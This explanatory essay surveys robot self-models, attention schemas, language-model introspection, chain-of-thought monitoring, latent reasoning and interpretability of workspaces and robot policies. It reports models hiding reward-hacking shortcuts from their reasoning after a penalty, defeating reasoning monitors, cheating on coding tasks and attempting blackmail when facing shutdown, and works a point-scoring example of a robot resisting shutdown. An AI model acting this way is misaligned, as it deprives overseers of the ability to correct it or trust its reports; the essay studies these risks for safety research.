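Most robots plan with a model of their body that engineers wrote, and this model becomes wrong when a leg breaks. In 2006, engineers at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that could work out its own shape. It made a random movement, recorded how far its body tilted, and generated 15 candidate models of its body that might explain the readings. It then looked for the movement on which the candidates disagreed most. With variance as the measure of disagreement, that movement is

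a* = the action a that maximises Varₘ[fₘ(a)]

where fₘ(a) is the tilt that model m predicts. Suppose two candidates both predict a tilt of 10° if the robot lifts its left leg, but predict 5° and 20° if it lifts its right leg. Lifting the right leg will show which candidate is better. After 16 movements, the robot used its best model to plan a way of walking.

The method found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that chose movements at random. The engineers then removed part of a leg. The robot estimated the remaining length, 9.7 cm, with an average error of 2.2 cm, compared with about 5 cm for the random versions. It used the new model to find another way to move forward. However, after the damage it could change only the limb lengths in its model, so the test used damage that the model could easily represent.

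Later robots learn body models from camera images. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) describes a robot that detects damage when its model's error suddenly grows, searches for the change that would explain the images, and updates the model from a few new observations. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), researchers bent part of a robot arm, and the arm's self-model recovered after retraining on data from the bent arm. The legged robot in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) needed only a camera on its body. After researchers replaced its right hind leg with a damaged one, it retrained its self-model until the predicted movements matched those measured from its video.

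A robot can also recover without diagnosing itself. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) introduced a method in which a damaged robot uses its earlier expectations about which movements work to guide a short series of trials. The robot found a way to compensate in less than two minutes. According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), methods that adapt the controller directly often assume that the damaged robot still resembles the simulation it trained in. Self-modelling can handle much larger changes, and the updated model works with general-purpose planning software.

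The error signal is the most useful part for safety. A robot whose body no longer matches its model could stop and call for help before it hits someone with a bent arm. But the signal doesn't show why the body changed. If an operator locks a joint to restrict a robot, a system designed to restore lost movement might treat the lock as damage and work around it, although the damage experiments didn't test this case.

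### Models of attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes that the brain controls its attention with an attention schema, a simplified model of what it is attending to. The idea comes from how the brain controls movement using a model of the body.

In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained a small network to catch a falling ball with a paddle. The ball moved through a 10-by-10-pixel grid filled with random noise. The agent could see clearly only inside a movable 3-by-3-pixel spotlight, so it had to keep the spotlight on the ball. Its attention schema was a second grid that showed the spotlight's position and nothing about the ball.

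With the schema, the agent learned both to follow the ball and to catch it. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers disabled the schema after training, but removing any input that a network has learned to use can have this effect. A more informative result is that agents that never had the schema learned poorly, although they received enough information to solve the task in principle.

Engineers may not need to build in an attention schema. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema in controlling* (2024) reports that an agent given spare capacity learned on its own to track its attention better. This weakens the case for a purpose-built module, but a schema that forms inside a general network would be harder to find and monitor.

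An attention schema might also help agents understand one another. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) reports preliminary experiments in which groups of agents did best when each used its schema as a recurrent internal control. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) then separated two possible reasons for this in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*. They recorded the attention patterns of one network, the sender, as it classified images, and scrambled half of them. A second network, the receiver, had to tell the real patterns from the scrambled ones, a task on which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

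| | Receiver without a schema | Receiver with a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender without a schema | 52.8% | 54.6% |
| Sender with a schema | 70.6% | 80.9% |

A schema in the receiver helped, but one in the sender helped much more. The main effect was to make a network easier for others to read. Networks with schemas were no better at classifying images, so the gain didn't come from a general increase in ability.

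Self-prediction may not explain all of this gain. The schema networks also had layers that switched some attention scores off completely, while the control networks had no such layers. Because the researchers recorded the scores after this step, the receiver may have recognised the pattern of zeros.

Farrell and colleagues also had pairs of networks colour in an image together, with a penalty for choosing the same pixels. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, compared with 1.91 for mixed pairs, in which only one did, and 1.76 for pairs without schemas. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels, apparently because its partner had become predictable. Such predictability could help people supervise a system, but could also help several AI systems coordinate against their supervisors. The receivers in these experiments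 were other networks, and nobody measured whether people found the attention patterns easier to read.

### Predicting internal states and errors

A network can learn to predict its own internal activity more generally. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave image and text classifiers this extra task by adding a term to the loss:

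L = w_c · L_c + (w_s / n) · Σᵢ (âᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here L_c is the classification loss, the a terms are the activity of n internal neurons, and the â terms are the network's predictions of that activity. The weights w_c and w_s set the importance of each task.

Training can reduce the second term by improving the predictions or by making the activity easier to predict. Constant activity is the easiest to predict, and the same shortcut causes collapse in a JEPA. The classification loss prevents collapse here, because a network with constant activity couldn't tell a 3 from an 8. But when the self-modelling weight was too high for the two smallest digit classifiers, they stopped learning to recognise digits properly.

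In all three sets of classifiers, self-modelling made the networks simpler by two measures. The weights in the last layer were less spread out, and the estimated number of parameters the network effectively uses decreased. Accuracy usually stayed the same or fell slightly, though it rose a little for film reviews. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that such networks should also be easier for other agents to predict. Neither measure shows whether a person could understand the network, and the classifiers were tiny compared with a language model.

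A more practical self-model would predict when the system is about to make a mistake. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built agents with both a workspace and a self-model, then removed each part separately. The agents moved around a small grid, saw a faint cue, and later reported which of two types it was and how confident they were. The self-model received a summary of the four-slot workspace, the agent's recurrent state and its intended action, and passed its output to the part that reported confidence.

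Removing the self-model barely changed accuracy, which fell from 88.5% to 88.2%, but the agent's confidence no longer indicated whether its answers were correct. Phua measured this with AUROC, the probability that the agent is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.50, which is chance, and the agent reported a confidence of about 0.54 regardless of the input.

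The wiring guaranteed much of this result. The part that reported confidence received input only from the self-model, while the part that chose actions bypassed it. The experiment therefore shows that designers can separate competence from self-assessment, but not that self-assessment always needs its own module. The agents also learned how confident to be from labels marking each answer right or wrong, and a robot in a new setting wouldn't have those labels.

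Phua also removed the workspace but kept the self-model. The agent's AUROC fell to 0.49, about chance level, so its confidence became uninformative rather than too high. A supervisor who relied on the agent's confidence would get no warning that it had become uninformative.

In a second task, agents had to remember two cues and report them at different times. They reported both correctly in 99.5% of episodes with four slots, 28.1% with two and 0% with none. The last result was again inevitable, because the cues could reach the rest of the agent only through the workspace. Two slots could in principle hold both cues, but Phua reduced the capacity after training, so the agents had no chance to adapt.

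In the third experiment, Phua found a weakness of broadcasting. Random noise equal to 4% of the normal signal in the workspace cut the accuracy of an agent without a self-model from 100% to 75%. Agents with a self-model still scored above 80% with noise at 50%. However, they remained robust when Phua switched the self-model off, so the protection must have come from something else in their design or training. In a smaller follow-up, two of five such agents fell to 75% with noise at about 17%.

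### What language models can report about themselves

A language model's descriptions of its own thinking are weak evidence by themselves, because the model was trained on many descriptions people wrote of their own thinking. Researchers therefore compare a model's reports with what they can measure or change inside it. Swapping soccer for rugby in Claude's J-space showed that some reports do depend on the internal state.

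Models' reports about themselves can also be wrong. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work at Anthropic in which Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 had little to do with how it got the answer. Claude described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn to do. Inside the network, one pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. Dehaene and Naccache point out that people also invent explanations for their own behaviour, and that human introspection is largely limited to slow, step-by-step thinking.

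A model's access to its own states also depends on how it stores them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a model that counts the characters in a line so that it can break the line at the right place. The count normally stays outside the J-space and enters it only if the task requires the model to use the count deliberately. In related work by Bogdan and Lindsey, a model stored facts about a person in one format while the text was discussing that person and in another format afterwards. It could answer explicit questions only from the first format.

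Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection more directly in 2025 by planting a concept in a model's internal state and asking whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the test, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an honest model can still give a false account of itself, so a supervisor can't rely on its answers to rule out a hidden goal.

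### The assistant's point of view

A language model trained only to predict text can continue a conversation from any participant's point of view. Later training turns it into an assistant with a consistent character. To see what this later training changes, Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the version that preceded it.

In one prompt, a user says they have taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. While the trained assistant was still reading this, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The earlier version showed words such as "pain" and "feels". Similarly, when users mentioned a death in passing, words of sympathy appeared in the assistant's J-space before it began to reply. The earlier version tended to represent such reactions only once it was writing the assistant's answer.

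Three further experiments tested for signs that the assistant monitors itself. In the first, the model played one of 40 characters, such as a demon or a poet, or continued a conversation in which the assistant had gradually drifted out of character. At the start of the model's turn, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the lens. They did not when the model answered as Claude, or in the earlier version.

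In the second, the researchers asked the model to choose between two outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply, committing it to the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option, and in nearly all the others it stopped. When the researchers made it begin with a factual error, or with a choice that was plainly wrong for someone else, it argued for the error only 3% of the time. An internal objection may therefore have no effect on what the model does.

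In the third experiment, Gurnee and colleagues again told the model not to think about a concept while copying a sentence. The concept usually appeared in the lens anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the earlier version. These words never appeared when the model was allowed to think about the concept. The researchers call this a tentative sign that the model evaluates its own thinking. But the model almost always failed to suppress the concept, so they couldn't check whether the words would disappear when it succeeded. The instruction alone might have produced them.

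There is better causal evidence that the J-space helps the model control what it says. Dehaene and Naccache describe a test in which Claude read about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country they implied, France, or a different one. Removing the direction for France from the early part of the J-space barely affected Claude's ability to name France when it was supposed to, but made it about five times as likely to name France when it was supposed to name another country.

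Dehaene and Naccache regard these findings as preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They want tests of whether the J-space also represents the model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge, the information a supervisor would most like to read.

A self-model may also carry bad dispositions. In the model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were most prominent when the researchers made its reply begin with "I". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the disposition may be tied to the model's identity. If so, the beginning of a reply is a good place for auditors to look. Giving a system a stronger sense of character would improve safety only if that character were good.

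### Would a body and a memory change this?

Before the later training, Claude already had a workspace, but its J-space wasn't tied to one point of view. A workspace can therefore exist without anything that plays the role of a self. Dehaene and Naccache argue that even the trained assistant's self must be very different from a person's, because it has no body that occupies a particular place and produces signals of pleasure or pain. It also has no episodic memory, the lasting memory of events, because a conversation doesn't change its long-term connections. They conclude that it probably lacks any sense of continuing from one conversation to the next.

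Engineers can supply part of this already. A language model that controls a humanoid receives images from one place, and those images show the results of its own movements. Pain is different, because a reading from a force sensor is just another input until something makes the system act to change it. The robots that recovered from damage had detailed models of their bodies, but they needed no drive to avoid being damaged again. A system can therefore model its body without having a drive to protect it, and adding that drive is a separate design decision.

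Memory also comes in more than one form. Suppose an agent writes in its notes that it failed to repair a pump on Tuesday. The next time it runs, it can read the note and warn its supervisor that it has failed at this repair before. Such notes would provide some of the record of experience that Zador and colleagues find missing in current AI. But the failure hasn't changed the model's weights, so the agent's skill at repairing pumps is the same. A programmer could also copy the note to another agent, which would then describe the failure as its own.

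Updating the weights after each experience would be closer to human memory, but it would raise the certification problem that Zador and colleagues describe. Dehaene and Naccache also mention that the model has no spontaneous activity between inputs, and adding a body or a memory would not necessarily provide it. Researchers could test what each addition contributes by giving one model a body, bodily drives and lasting memory one at a time, and checking after each step whether it predicts its own errors better or acts more to protect itself. Neither paper on Claude's workspace reports such an experiment.

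### A body worth protecting

In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors. Like animals, these robots would have to keep their internal conditions within safe limits. Each robot would have something like feelings, through which it would sense how well it was doing. Man and Damasio hoped that a machine that could come to harm would care about the effects of its actions. They also proposed linking its feelings to those of others, so that its concern would extend to them.

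A simple model shows what each part contributes. Let h be the current level of something the robot needs, such as charge, and h* the level it aims for. Its distress is D = (h* − h)², and the amount it tries to reduce is

D(total) = D(self) + c · D(other)

where c determines how much another's distress counts. Suppose the robot is 1 unit short of charge and its partner is 4 units short, so their distress is 1 and 16. If the robot gives away one unit, the figures become 4 and 9. With c = 0, the gift raises the robot's total from 1 to 4, so it keeps the charge. With c = 1, the total falls from 17 to 13, and it shares. Vulnerability gives the robot a measure of distress, but its concern for the partner comes entirely from c.

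Naoto Yoshida and Man tested this in 2024 with simulated agents that had to look after their own needs in three simple environments. The agents learned to help a partner only when the partner's distress directly affected their own wellbeing, not when they could merely observe the partner's condition. This supports the idea of linking an agent's feelings to those of others, but shows that a vulnerable body isn't enough. A robot would also have to infer how a person feels, and it might find ways to raise its estimate of the person's wellbeing without helping them, as in Byrnes's example of drugging people until they seem grateful.

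The opposing argument is that a robot with a body to protect has a reason to resist being switched off. Man and Damasio explicitly wanted intelligent machines to have self-preservation as an overarching goal, so this incentive would be more than a possible side effect. For example, a robot might earn 1 point for every hour its body is in good condition. If it loses 2 points by blocking a shutdown but gets ten more such hours, it gains 8 points by resisting and none by complying.

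Whether a robot resists shutdown depends on how its designers score the time when it is off. If it loses points whenever its body is in poor condition and scores zero when switched off, it has no reason to resist. It might even prefer shutdown to hard work that would wear out its joints. Designers could try to make the robot indifferent to shutdown, but they would have to get the balance right in situations they hadn't foreseen. A drive to protect its body could also conflict with concern for others, for example when the robot could save a person only by damaging itself.

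A system doesn't need a body to act against its own shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has no body, sometimes attempted blackmail in the test described earlier once researchers had removed its signs of test-awareness. In one of these runs, it treated the shutdown as real in its written reasoning. The test can't show whether the model was protecting itself, pursuing its assigned work or acting out a familiar kind of story. Building a system without a body would therefore remove one motive for resisting shutdown, but not all.

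Researchers have shown that robots can adapt to damage, networks can learn to predict their own states, and simulated agents can help one another when their needs are linked. None of these experiments combined a body to protect, concern for people and an off switch the agent could disable. Until someone tests that combination, engineers can get much of the practical benefit of a body model without giving the robot a drive for self-preservation. A robot can detect that its knee has failed, report the fault and wait for repair without a goal of staying switched on.

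## Reading a system that does not think in words

An engineered workspace gives a supervisor a single place to inspect, but it may hold vectors that do not correspond to words. A supervisor can read a language model's chain of thought because it is text, but that text may leave out or misrepresent what determined the answer. Whether a system with separate parts is easier to inspect than a language model therefore depends on how well people can decode the vectors and how accurately the chain of thought reflects what determined the answer.

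### The case for readable reasoning

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping models' reasoning in words. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They recommend monitors, usually other language models, that read a model's reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour so that developers can block the action or examine it. Misbehaviour has often been surprisingly easy to see in the written reasoning. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training, or written that they were transferring money because of instructions on a website.

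On hard tasks, a model has to write its reasoning down because one pass through its layers allows only a limited number of steps. Suppose a network has 100 layers and each can perform one step of a calculation. A calculation with 1,000 steps, each depending on the last, then takes ten passes, with at least nine written tokens between them. On easier tasks, models often write out reasoning they don't need. A monitor can still catch misbehaviour in this reasoning, but a model could stop writing it without losing any ability.

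Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a model's written reasoning reflects its thinking more closely when the model needs that reasoning to complete the task, according to METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. In one test, a model had to solve a difficult science question while making its reasoning appear to be about a different subject. Without help, neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Gemini 2.5 Pro fooled the monitor checking their reasoning.

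Newer models are better at this. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety documents, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often defeat a monitor when it has a reason to. Doing so lowers its performance on hard tasks, as the argument about necessity predicts.

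Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, the text may contain only the harmless part. Some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and models can do more in a single pass as they improve. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring as an extra layer of protection, and warn that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

Korbak and colleagues also expect readable reasoning to be easy to lose. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does nothing to keep the reasoning in clear English. Training that makes the final answer look good can change the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both. Developers could also lose readable reasoning by adopting an architecture that reasons in vectors. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results and consider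 them before adopting such an architecture. They don't want an absolute rule that reasoning must stay readable, because directly training the reasoning might sometimes make a model much safer.

### When training penalises the words

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how such training can go wrong. It analyses a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

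The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In the passage that Cheng quotes, Google adds that features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, while terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would therefore have thought it was improving. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

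In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the affected run. That run wasn't part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a leading system.

Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Google does use its monitors to find and fix flaws in its training tasks. Korbak and colleagues warn that even this could favour models whose reasoning escapes notice, because developers fix only the flaws they find.

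An engineered workspace could have the same problem. If developers penalised a system whenever its workspace decoded into a harmful plan, the system could learn to keep the plan inside one module, or to encode it in a form the decoder misreads. The workspace is convenient to monitor because it is a separate channel, but it stays informative only if training doesn't reward the system for hiding things from the monitor.

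### Reasoning in vectors

Some experimental language models already reason without words. Instead of choosing a token after each pass, a latent reasoning model feeds its last vector h straight into the next one:

ordinary: next input = embedding(token chosen from h)

latent: next input = h, sometimes after a small learned transformation

A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a vector of several thousand numbers can carry far more. A model that reasons in such vectors can therefore use fewer steps, but those steps produce no text to monitor.

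So far, these models mainly save computation. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied two designs, Coconut and CODI, that take six latent steps before answering. On school math problems, a CODI model with 1 billion parameters used about 13 tokens per problem and got 56.0% right. The same base model, trained to reason in words, used about 30 tokens and got 59.4% right.

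When Dilgren and Wiegreffe shortened or removed models' latent reasoning on two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answers. Models that reasoned in words needed 47–98% of their reasoning to reach a stable answer. Someone who decoded the latent reasoning on these puzzles might have found a convincing argument that had no effect on the answer.

The steps did matter in mathematics, where they were also fairly readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each latent vector into its ten highest-scoring words and searched these for the expected solution. In one problem, the model had to work out the total time someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top words at successive points included "30", "40" and "70", which are the two products and their sum. The researchers found a complete expected solution in 65–93% of correct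 answers, depending on the model.

Searching for the expected solution can't reveal an unexpected one, so the researchers developed a second method that proposes possible steps and then changes the problem to check them. For example, if the number of crosswords rises from three to four, a vector that encodes 3 × 10 should change from "30" to "40". They could confirm a solution for most correct answers but only for a minority of wrong ones. The method therefore fails most often on wrong answers, which a supervisor most needs explained, though a failure could be a sign that the answer is wrong.

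Researchers disagree about how much meaning these vectors have. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in models with up to 8 billion parameters, the vectors encode meaningful steps, and that changing them along directions found by its probes improves reasoning without retraining. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that patterns earlier researchers took as signs of latent reasoning also appear in models that don't feed their vectors back, and even in untrained ones. The two results are compatible because the second paper also found that the influence of latent steps varies widely. Steps with little influence often stay nearly the same, while influential steps change in a more structured way. Researchers therefore need to check that changing a vector affects the answer before they interpret it.

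### Detecting behaviour without a transcript

A supervisor may only need to know whether a system is doing one particular thing. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested whether a monitor could tell when a model relied on a hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". They counted a model as relying on the hint only if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The monitor saw only the run with the hint. Because the hints were correct, the monitor couldn't succeed by looking for wrong answers.

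The most consistent monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal vectors while it produces the answer. The probe worked about as well whether the model had reasoned in words, in vectors or not at all. In mathematics, a monitor that read the written reasoning could match the probe, because the steps might lead to 960 while the model answered 1020. In question answering, several explanations can fit the same answer, and the hint was detectable from the text less often.

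Ferreira and colleagues also translated the latent steps into text and trained a monitor on that text. The monitor worked about as well as the probe in mathematics but less well in question answering. The probe could therefore detect the use of hints in the network even when the translated reasoning didn't reveal it.

This result weakens the assumption that latent reasoning is impossible to supervise, but the conditions were favourable. The models had 1 billion parameters, and the researchers had trained them to exploit hints. The probe also learned from examples the researchers had labelled, and nobody can label examples of a goal they haven't thought of. A person reading a chain of thought, by contrast, can notice something unexpected.

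### What a decoder may invent

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers what developers would need in order to argue that a powerful model is safe. If the model's reasoning stops being readable, the paper suggests training another model to translate it into text. The decoders of a global latent workspace similarly turn a shared vector back into an image or a description. In both cases, a supervisor sees the decoded output, which may contain details that the original representation doesn't.

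Suppose a workspace vector records that a cup is on a table but not what colour the cup is, and that half the cups in training were red and half were blue. A decoder trained to minimise the squared error of each pixel will produce the average:

d(z) = average of x, over all training images x that share the vector z

If a system's internal state doesn't settle whether a cup is red or blue, a decoder that averages the two will draw a purple cup, even if there were no purple cups in the training data. A decoder trained to produce realistic images will draw a sharp red or blue cup, which is more misleading because the colour looks like something the system knows. A decoder that writes sentences can mislead in the same way by adding a colour that cups often have.

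To check whether a decoder added a detail, researchers can run a randomized decoder on the same vector many times. Any detail that varies between the drawings is probably the decoder's addition. They can also change the colour of the real cup and see whether the vector changes. A decoder may add the same false detail every time, so only the second test shows whether the detail came from the input. Neither test shows whether the rest of the system uses the information. In the workspace that added digits, for instance, some states had no effect on the answer.

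### Testing what a message does

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, published in November 2026, introduced a way to find out what modules do with the messages they exchange. In its main example, one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. The question is where the football is. Jeff has it and is in the room, so the correct answer is "room".

The module that stores who has the football could send Jeff's name to the location module, which would then look up where he is. The paper calls this recombination, and it is how a broadcast should work under global workspace theory. But if the sender also learns the locations during training, it could compute "room" by itself and the location module would only pass it on, which is relay. The network gives the right answer either way, so accuracy can't distinguish recombination from relay. Cutting the channel can't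 distinguish them either, because the network fails in both cases.

The researchers instead replaced the message with one from a second story. Bill is in the hospital in the original story, but in the second he has the football and is in the kitchen. The location module keeps its records from the original story, so each possibility leads to a different answer.

| What the location module does with the new message | Answer |
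|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room, where Jeff is in the original story |
| Relays the answer it contains | Kitchen, where Bill is in the second story |
| Recombines it with its own records | Hospital, where Bill is in the original story |

If Bill had been in the kitchen in both stories, relay and recombination would have produced the same answer. Researchers often swap internal states without ruling this out. The paper used only cases with three different answers, and first tested the method on small networks built so that only relay or only recombination was possible. The method identified the right one in all 4,096 cases.

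The researchers then applied four tests to AFGW, their workspace language model with 6.9 million parameters. They trained four versions, which answered 98% of the questions that needed both kinds of fact.

The first test was to switch the workspace off. Accuracy fell by 69–78 percentage points on questions that needed facts from more than one module, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that needed only one module's facts. The models therefore depended on the workspace. Without it, they scored 21–27% on the multi-module questions, although the best guesses from the receiving module's facts alone would have scored 46–53%.

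Swapping the message produced the answer that recombination predicts in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the swap. After the swap, 1.0% of answers matched the relay prediction and 0.7% stayed the same.

In the third test, the researchers examined how the message works. They left the new message in place but restored the location module's original search of its records, which brought back the original answer in all but one case. When they restored the original message and installed the altered search, the effect of the swap returned, again in all but one case. The message evidently works by determining whose record the location module looks for.

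The last test involved training a version in which three modules, with facts about places, colours and access rights, read the same message. After a single swap, all three gave the answers that recombination predicts in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without the swap, so the message works as a broadcast.

### The same diagram, a different computation

Recombination isn't guaranteed. The researchers also trained two models with the same architecture, in which the sender could read both kinds of fact. For one, they randomly replaced the receiver's facts during training, so that only the sender could work out the answer. Both models got at least 511 of 512 new questions right, and both failed without the workspace. An ordinary swap changed their answers in the same way. But in the three-answer test, the model with randomised facts relayed in 511 of 512 cases, while the other recombined in all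 512.

Randomising the facts in only a quarter of the training examples was enough to produce relay most of the time. An architecture diagram therefore shows where information can go, but not what a trained system does with it. Someone monitoring the workspace would find a finished answer in the model that relays, but only a person's name in the model that recombines, because the last step happens inside the receiver, where they aren't looking.

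A third kind of model had a competitive broadcast that it barely used. One of its modules could read all the facts, and the model's output could come directly from that module. Silencing the broadcast left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct, and replacing its contents changed no answers. Monitoring that workspace would therefore have revealed almost nothing relevant to the answers. AFGW avoids this problem because no module can read all the facts and the workspace has no direct connection to the output. A workspace that engineers can usefully monitor would need similar restrictions, which might reduce performance in a larger system.

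Switching off a channel can also make its influence look too small, because a channel can carry information that affects behaviour even when the system can work without it. Two models had a second route between the modules, and switching off the workspace lowered their scores by only 22 and 6 answers out of 512. But swapping the message changed 76 and 134 answers to the ones that recombination predicts, while random noise of the same size did so in only 3 and 2 cases.

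The paper lists similar surprises from earlier research. Agents trained to communicate have invented codes for answers instead of describing what they see. In networks built from modules that each handle part of a problem, some modules have stopped doing their intended jobs while the network still answered correctly.

The largest network in these tests was Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It had to generate a name and later look up that name in a table of codes. When its internal representation of the name was swapped, 71 of 128 answers matched what recombination predicts, up from 12. The method can therefore work outside purpose-built models, but researchers have to know where the message is and how the system would answer for each possible message. Both are much harder to identify for a robot's plan to cross a busy room than for a simple fact such as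 a football being in a kitchen.

### Concepts inside robot policies

Vision-language-action models are much larger than AFGW and already control robots. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) was the first attempt to inspect these systems with tools for inspecting language models. Although the models had learned to output only movements, fewer than 25% of the neurons in the examined layers had shifted to predicting them during training. Many of the others still represented concepts that people can recognise.

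Researchers can test such a concept by strengthening it. If v is the direction for "slow" in the model's internal vectors, they replace each vector h with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength, and watch the robot. The study found that concepts such as "slow" affect movement in the expected way. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also read the robot's state and its actions from these vectors with simple linear methods, and steered a physical robot without retraining the model. How well this worked varied with the model, the data and the feature.

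This could improve safety by letting an operator slow a robot near people without retraining it. But a direction linked to slowness might also affect the grip, and a slow robot can still crush something. Where possible, a hard limit on motor speed would be a more reliable safeguard.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) explains why language-model tools transfer poorly to robots. A researcher can often guess what a feature of a language model means from the words that activate it. A robot policy outputs movements instead, and checking the effect of a change means running the whole task again. Jin and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a long list, and matched the features to events in the robot's movement rather than to text. This gave the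 strongest effects on OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion parameters, and also worked on π0.5. However, some features were hard to use, and strong changes exposed risks of their own.

These methods still don't show which input a robot needs at each moment. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) argues that existing work links concepts to actions but doesn't measure how an image or instruction affects later movements and, through them, whether the task succeeds. A camera may be essential for finding a cup but matter less once the gripper has closed around it. A supervisor who knows only that the policy represents "cup" can't tell whether the policy would detect the cup slipping.

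### Robots that reason in words

Some robots write out their reasoning before they move, so a supervisor can read it. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a gap between the plan such a robot writes and what its movements achieve. For example, a robot might reach for the blue cup after writing that it will pick up the red one.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that reasoning can improve a robot's actions without truthfully showing how the robot chose them. In their example, a fallen tree blocks a car's lane, and the car's model writes that it will change lanes because the next one is clear. If the tree is the reason for the lane change, the car should continue straight when the tree is removed from the image.

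Researchers examined 200 driving scenes with two versions of Alpamayo, a model that writes its reasoning before it plans a path. One version had learned from demonstrations, and the other had received further training with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning matched the scene, and the researchers compared the planned paths with an expert's. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The model seems able to choose a better path without relying on its written reasoning, though a study of 200 scenes with one annotator can't show how.

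The most direct test is to change the words. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right" in the reasoning, a car governed by its words should turn right. This resembles the test with the football, since it changes a message and checks what the next stage does with it. Foutter and colleagues consider such tests impractical as a training target, so they trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check the text for consistency. It makes five checks, such as whether the description fits the scene and whether the path fits the decision. The overall score is

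F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

where each R is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails. One contradiction makes F zero. If each check passed independently 95% of the time, only 77% of the traces would pass all five.

Rewarding the driving model for consistency raised its score for truthful reasoning by 4% compared with an existing method that matches reasoning to actions, and by 18% compared with training on path error alone. On artificial scenes with rare events, it was 1.6 times as responsive to changes as a leading model. The responsiveness result matters more, because a model could learn to write consistent explanations for decisions it makes in some other way. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent trace doesn't prove that the words caused the action. Google's result is a reason to take this possibility seriously, because Pinocchio also trains on a monitor's judgement of the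 reasoning.

Developers also have practical reasons to avoid written reasoning. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) used 2,592.5 hours of robot data with written reasoning, the largest such collection so far. When a robot had to write its reasoning before each action, mistakes in the text carried over into its movements, and the writing took time. The paper's model, ERVLA, therefore learns from written reasoning in training but normally acts without writing any. It succeeded in 86.9% of trials on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks with changed lighting, layouts and camera positions.

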